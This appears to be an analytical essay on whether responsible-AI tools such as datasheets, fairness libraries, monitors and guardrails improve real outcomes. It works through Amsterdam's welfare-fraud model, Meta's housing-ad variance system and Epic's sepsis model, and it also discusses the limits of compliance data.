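Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, asked 23 participants to think aloud while they worked on a problem with a dataset that raised ethical issues. Some had a datasheet and some did not, and the datasheet helped people recognise those issues. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants, and recognising a problem in an exercise is easier than delaying a product because of it.

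In one experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote 42 detailed model cards, and the study measured a real-world outcome, the number of downloads. Downloads rose moderately after the cards appeared. This could mean that more people used the models well, or only that more people used them. The increase might still give developers a reason to write cards.

For *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 AI engineers to different working conditions and asked them to build models that predicted people's mathematics scores, which the researchers could then compare with the true scores. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The experiment tested more basic conditions than the use of a toolkit, but it shows that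 researchers can randomise engineers and judge the models they produce, which is the kind of evidence needed for the third claim. Few researchers have done the same for fairness libraries or checklists.

Tools can also change decisions for the worse. In a 2020 study of software that explains models' predictions, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted charts they did not fully understand, and some used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Practitioners have misused fairness libraries in similar ways, so wider use of these tools does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

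LinkedIn's evaluation is typical of the live evaluations that Naveed and colleagues identified. The company built AlerTiger, which looks for anomalies in models' inputs and outputs, and ran it on most of its production models for over a year. Its engineers reported that the monitor found several faults and that fixing them led to significant gains in business metrics. This is a better result than a benchmark score because somebody acted on the alerts. But LinkedIn had no comparison group, and its engineers might have found some of the faults without the monitor. Naveed and colleagues class such gains as indirect evidence about a monitor because they depend on fixing faults as well as detecting them.

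Guardrails are easier to test because they act immediately. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) filter a language model's inputs and outputs. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to extract dangerous information, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On ordinary traffic, the model refused 0.38 percentage points more requests, and computing costs rose by about 24%. This is strong evidence that the filter changes what the model does, but whether fewer people come to harm depends on how many real attackers would have succeeded without it and what else they could have used, neither of which the company can observe.

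### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare office is the best-documented case of an organisation that used almost every available tool and then measured the result. Its caseworkers check each benefit application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening, because it hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

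Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that excluded nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, consulted data-protection officials and Deloitte, and completed a human-rights assessment. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics but still wanted the project stopped.

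Amsterdam defined fairness by the share of each group that its welfare fraud model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

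The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, the counterpart of predictive parity. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Developers reweighted the training data, using a method like those in fairness libraries, and most of the gap between these groups disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

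In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying the applications that deserved flagging. The bias also changed direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, women by 22%. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023.

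Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants, so a cut-off that suited the training data would flag too many people in practice. That explains the extra investigations but not the reversal. Chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a gap of 22% or more between men and women would arise by chance about one time in five, or about one time in 20 if the model wrongly flagged 20%. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped to settle the question but would have exposed more people to the model.

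Accounts also differ on whether the pilot had a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If that is right, different applicants, rather than the model, could explain some of the change between the test and the pilot.

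The fairness test led the developers to correct for bias, because they knew they would lose the project if they couldn't remove it. The correction worked on the test data but failed in use. An official with the power to stop the system saw the live measurements and stopped it. This operational oversight limited the harm to one pilot.

It is much less clear that applicants ended up better off. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias, then postponed it several times. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. One councillor wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to people in need.

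The tools also influenced which harms the city noticed. The city did not check for bias against parents, whom the first model was already more likely to flag wrongly. Lighthouse Reports found that correcting for nationality had widened the gap between parents and others.

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use, but its entry, *Researchworthiness*, still presents the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. The entry does not explain why the model was dropped, even though it was edited in September 2025, almost two years after the city ended the pilot because of poor results.

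### Meta's housing advertisements

Unlike Amsterdam's model, Meta's system for housing advertisements had a numerical target that a court could enforce. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms chose who saw housing advertisements based partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Under a settlement the same month, described in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, dropped one of its advertising tools and agreed to build a new one, the Variance Reduction System.

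For each advertisement, the system compares the people who were eligible to see it with the people who saw it. The difference, called the variance, is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If 50% of the eligible audience are women but women account for 56% of the views, the variance for sex is 6%. The targets specify how many advertisements must stay within a variance of 5% or 10%.

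Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the government accepted, verified the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the following figures for May to August 2024, which cover advertisements with at least 300 views.

| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Target share of advertisements | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
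| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, as it did for advertisements with more than 1,000 views, but 36% of the advertisements in the table had a variance above 5% for race. The target allowed this, so compliance does not mean that the audiences matched.

Guidehouse recalculated the shares and got exactly Meta's figures, but it worked from totals Meta had supplied for each advertisement. It had no access to records of individual users, so it used artificial data to test the earlier steps, such as how Meta samples the eligible audience. Meta estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods, and assigns a user to a group when the probability reaches 50%. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cut-off but considered 50% reasonable. None of its six technical observations altered its conclusion.

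The settlement is good evidence for the third claim. Meta built a new system to meet targets it would not otherwise have faced, and an outsider checked the calculations every few months. The Justice Department lists five verification reports from June 2023 to October 2024 and says court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026.

However, Guidehouse compared Meta's results with the targets, not with how Meta delivered housing advertisements before the settlement. Outside experiments are more informative about that comparison. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system by buying real advertisements. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers also pointed out that the settlement counts views rather than individuals,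 and that Meta could comply by showing an advertisement less often to the favoured group. Some fairness libraries try to avoid this kind of levelling down.

Housing law is meant to let people find a home without discrimination, and none of these measurements shows whether they can. A woman who sees an advertisement for a flat may not apply, or the landlord may turn her down. The target changed who saw the advertisements, but its effect on who got the flats is unknown.

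### Hospital prediction models

Hospitals have the best outcome data of the three cases and a long history of running trials. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, sold hundreds of hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals could switch it on without first testing it on their own patients.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test, based on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but they made up less than 3% of the stays with an alert.

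A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), suggested why earlier results might have looked better. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests, those orders enter the record that the model uses. When the researchers used only the predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model performed close to chance.

The Michigan work strongly supports checking a purchased model locally. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data, apparently because of outside measurement. But the studies measured predictions, so they can't show whether patients did better in hospitals that checked the model than in hospitals that didn't.

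A trial of the same company's sepsis warnings shows that a model's accuracy can be a misleading guide to its effect on outcomes. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care or to ordinary care plus the warnings, which also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. A mediocre model was apparently useful when a particular person was responsible for responding to it. The trial was small and took place in one emergency department. It also tested the warnings and the pharmacist together, so it does not show how much either would have achieved alone.

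Researchers could test monitoring the same way, by randomly choosing which hospitals receive a drift monitor for their sepsis model and comparing treatment delays a year later. Surveys so far show only how many hospitals evaluate their models. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65% used predictive models (Nong et al., 2025). Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had evaluated it for bias. Government figures for 2024 are higher, at roughly four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias.

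The increase is encouraging, but a hospital that ran one brief check and one that reviews its models every month could both have answered yes. Hospitals with more money were also more likely to check their models. If their patients do better, the reason may be other things that money pays for, such as nurses, rather than the checks.

### Why compliance data can mislead

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that data companies already collect often can't support a claim that one system is better than another. Regulators and buyers will be tempted to fill these gaps with such data. The paper's example is self-driving cars. California has required companies to report each time a test car's automated system disengaged, along with the miles driven. A ranking based on those reports, which newspapers could easily produce, would favor companies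 that test on quiet roads, where disengagements are rarer than in city traffic. Federal crash reports do not include the number of miles driven, so a large fleet can look worse than a small one because it has more crashes, even if it is safer per mile.

Lin and colleagues describe five ways in which the data and the claim can fail to match, and all five apply outside transport.

| Mismatch | Example |
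|---|---|
| What the data measure is not the quality of interest | Meta's variance describes who sees an advertisement, not who gets a home |
| The number of opportunities for failure is unknown | A lender reports five faults but not how many applications it handled |
| The conditions differ | Over half of Amsterdam's training cases deserved investigation, far more than in real use |
| Companies record events differently | One lender logs every alert and another logs only confirmed faults |
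| The company controls the evidence | Guidehouse had to rely on totals from Meta |

Monitors are particularly hard to judge from the faults that companies record, because better monitoring finds more faults. Suppose two lenders each have ten faults a year. The first has good monitoring and finds eight, while the second finds two. A regulator who counted reported faults would conclude that the first lender was four times worse, and that lender's managers would have a reason to monitor less. The ratios that employers publish under New York's hiring law have a related weakness, because they leave out employers that didn't publish an audit.

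Comparing one company before and after it adopts a tool can be just as misleading. The lender's true ratio is normally 0.85, but the measured ratio falls below 0.80 by chance in about 8% of quarters. Managers are most likely to buy a new tool after one of those quarters. The next measurement will probably be close to 0.85 even if the tool does nothing, but the vendor and the manager will be inclined to credit the tool.

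Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators agree to an "evaluation contract" before looking at the results. The contract would state the intended claim and what data would support it, specifying the outcome, the number of opportunities for it to occur, the comparison, the conditions of use and how the data are produced. For the lender's monitor, the outcome might be wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications, and the comparison might be between loan products that received the monitor in random order over two years. The lender has to plan some of this before launch, because it can't later recover information it never logged.

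The proposal is conceptual, and its only detailed example is driving. It also cannot solve the problem that the organisation with the best data usually has the most to gain from a good result. For instance, an analysis of 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's cars could compare their crash rate per mile with that of human drivers only because Waymo supplied the mileage.

### Using tools before the trials exist

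It can be reasonable to use these tools before trials prove that they help people. Lin and colleagues accept that monitoring data are valuable for detecting incidents and improving systems, and object only to using them for claims they can't support. Berman and colleagues, who have built responsible-AI tools themselves, worry that too narrow a focus on evaluation could suppress new ideas. They draw on the examples of education and medicine, which developed their standards of evidence over decades. The US Department of Education, for example, runs a clearinghouse that judges the quality of studies of teaching methods.

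The evidence a tool needs depends partly on how directly it works. The lender's quarterly ratio is simple arithmetic on its own decisions, and the income fault would lower that ratio. If such a fault begins about once in five years, and finding it early saves 102 approvals, the monitor saves about 20 approvals a year on average. If staff would have found half the faults just as quickly without the monitor, it saves about ten. The lender spends a few hours on each calculation and investigates a false alarm about once every three years. A manager can reasonably decide, without a trial, that the benefit justifies this work.

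Any effect a checklist has on the same applicants is less direct. One of its questions has to prompt a discussion, the discussion has to change a decision, and the new decision has to be better than the old one. Any of these steps can fail, so making a whole industry complete a checklist takes more evidence to justify than having one team try it.

Organisations can also get some of that evidence with little extra effort. When the lender tests its monitor with altered copies of old records, it could give the alerts to one group of analysts and not another, and measure how long each group takes to find the fault. The experiment would put no applicant at risk and test the third claim directly. It would also include the human part of the work, which matters because, in the company incidents of 2025, internal tests missed faults that users then reported.

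The standard should be higher when an organisation uses a tool's result as permission to go ahead. In Amsterdam, the corrected model's good scores allowed the pilot to start. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," the project manager told reporters. The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 applications, and the good scores did not hold in practice. By comparison, a false alarm from the lender's monitor takes up a few days of an analyst's time.
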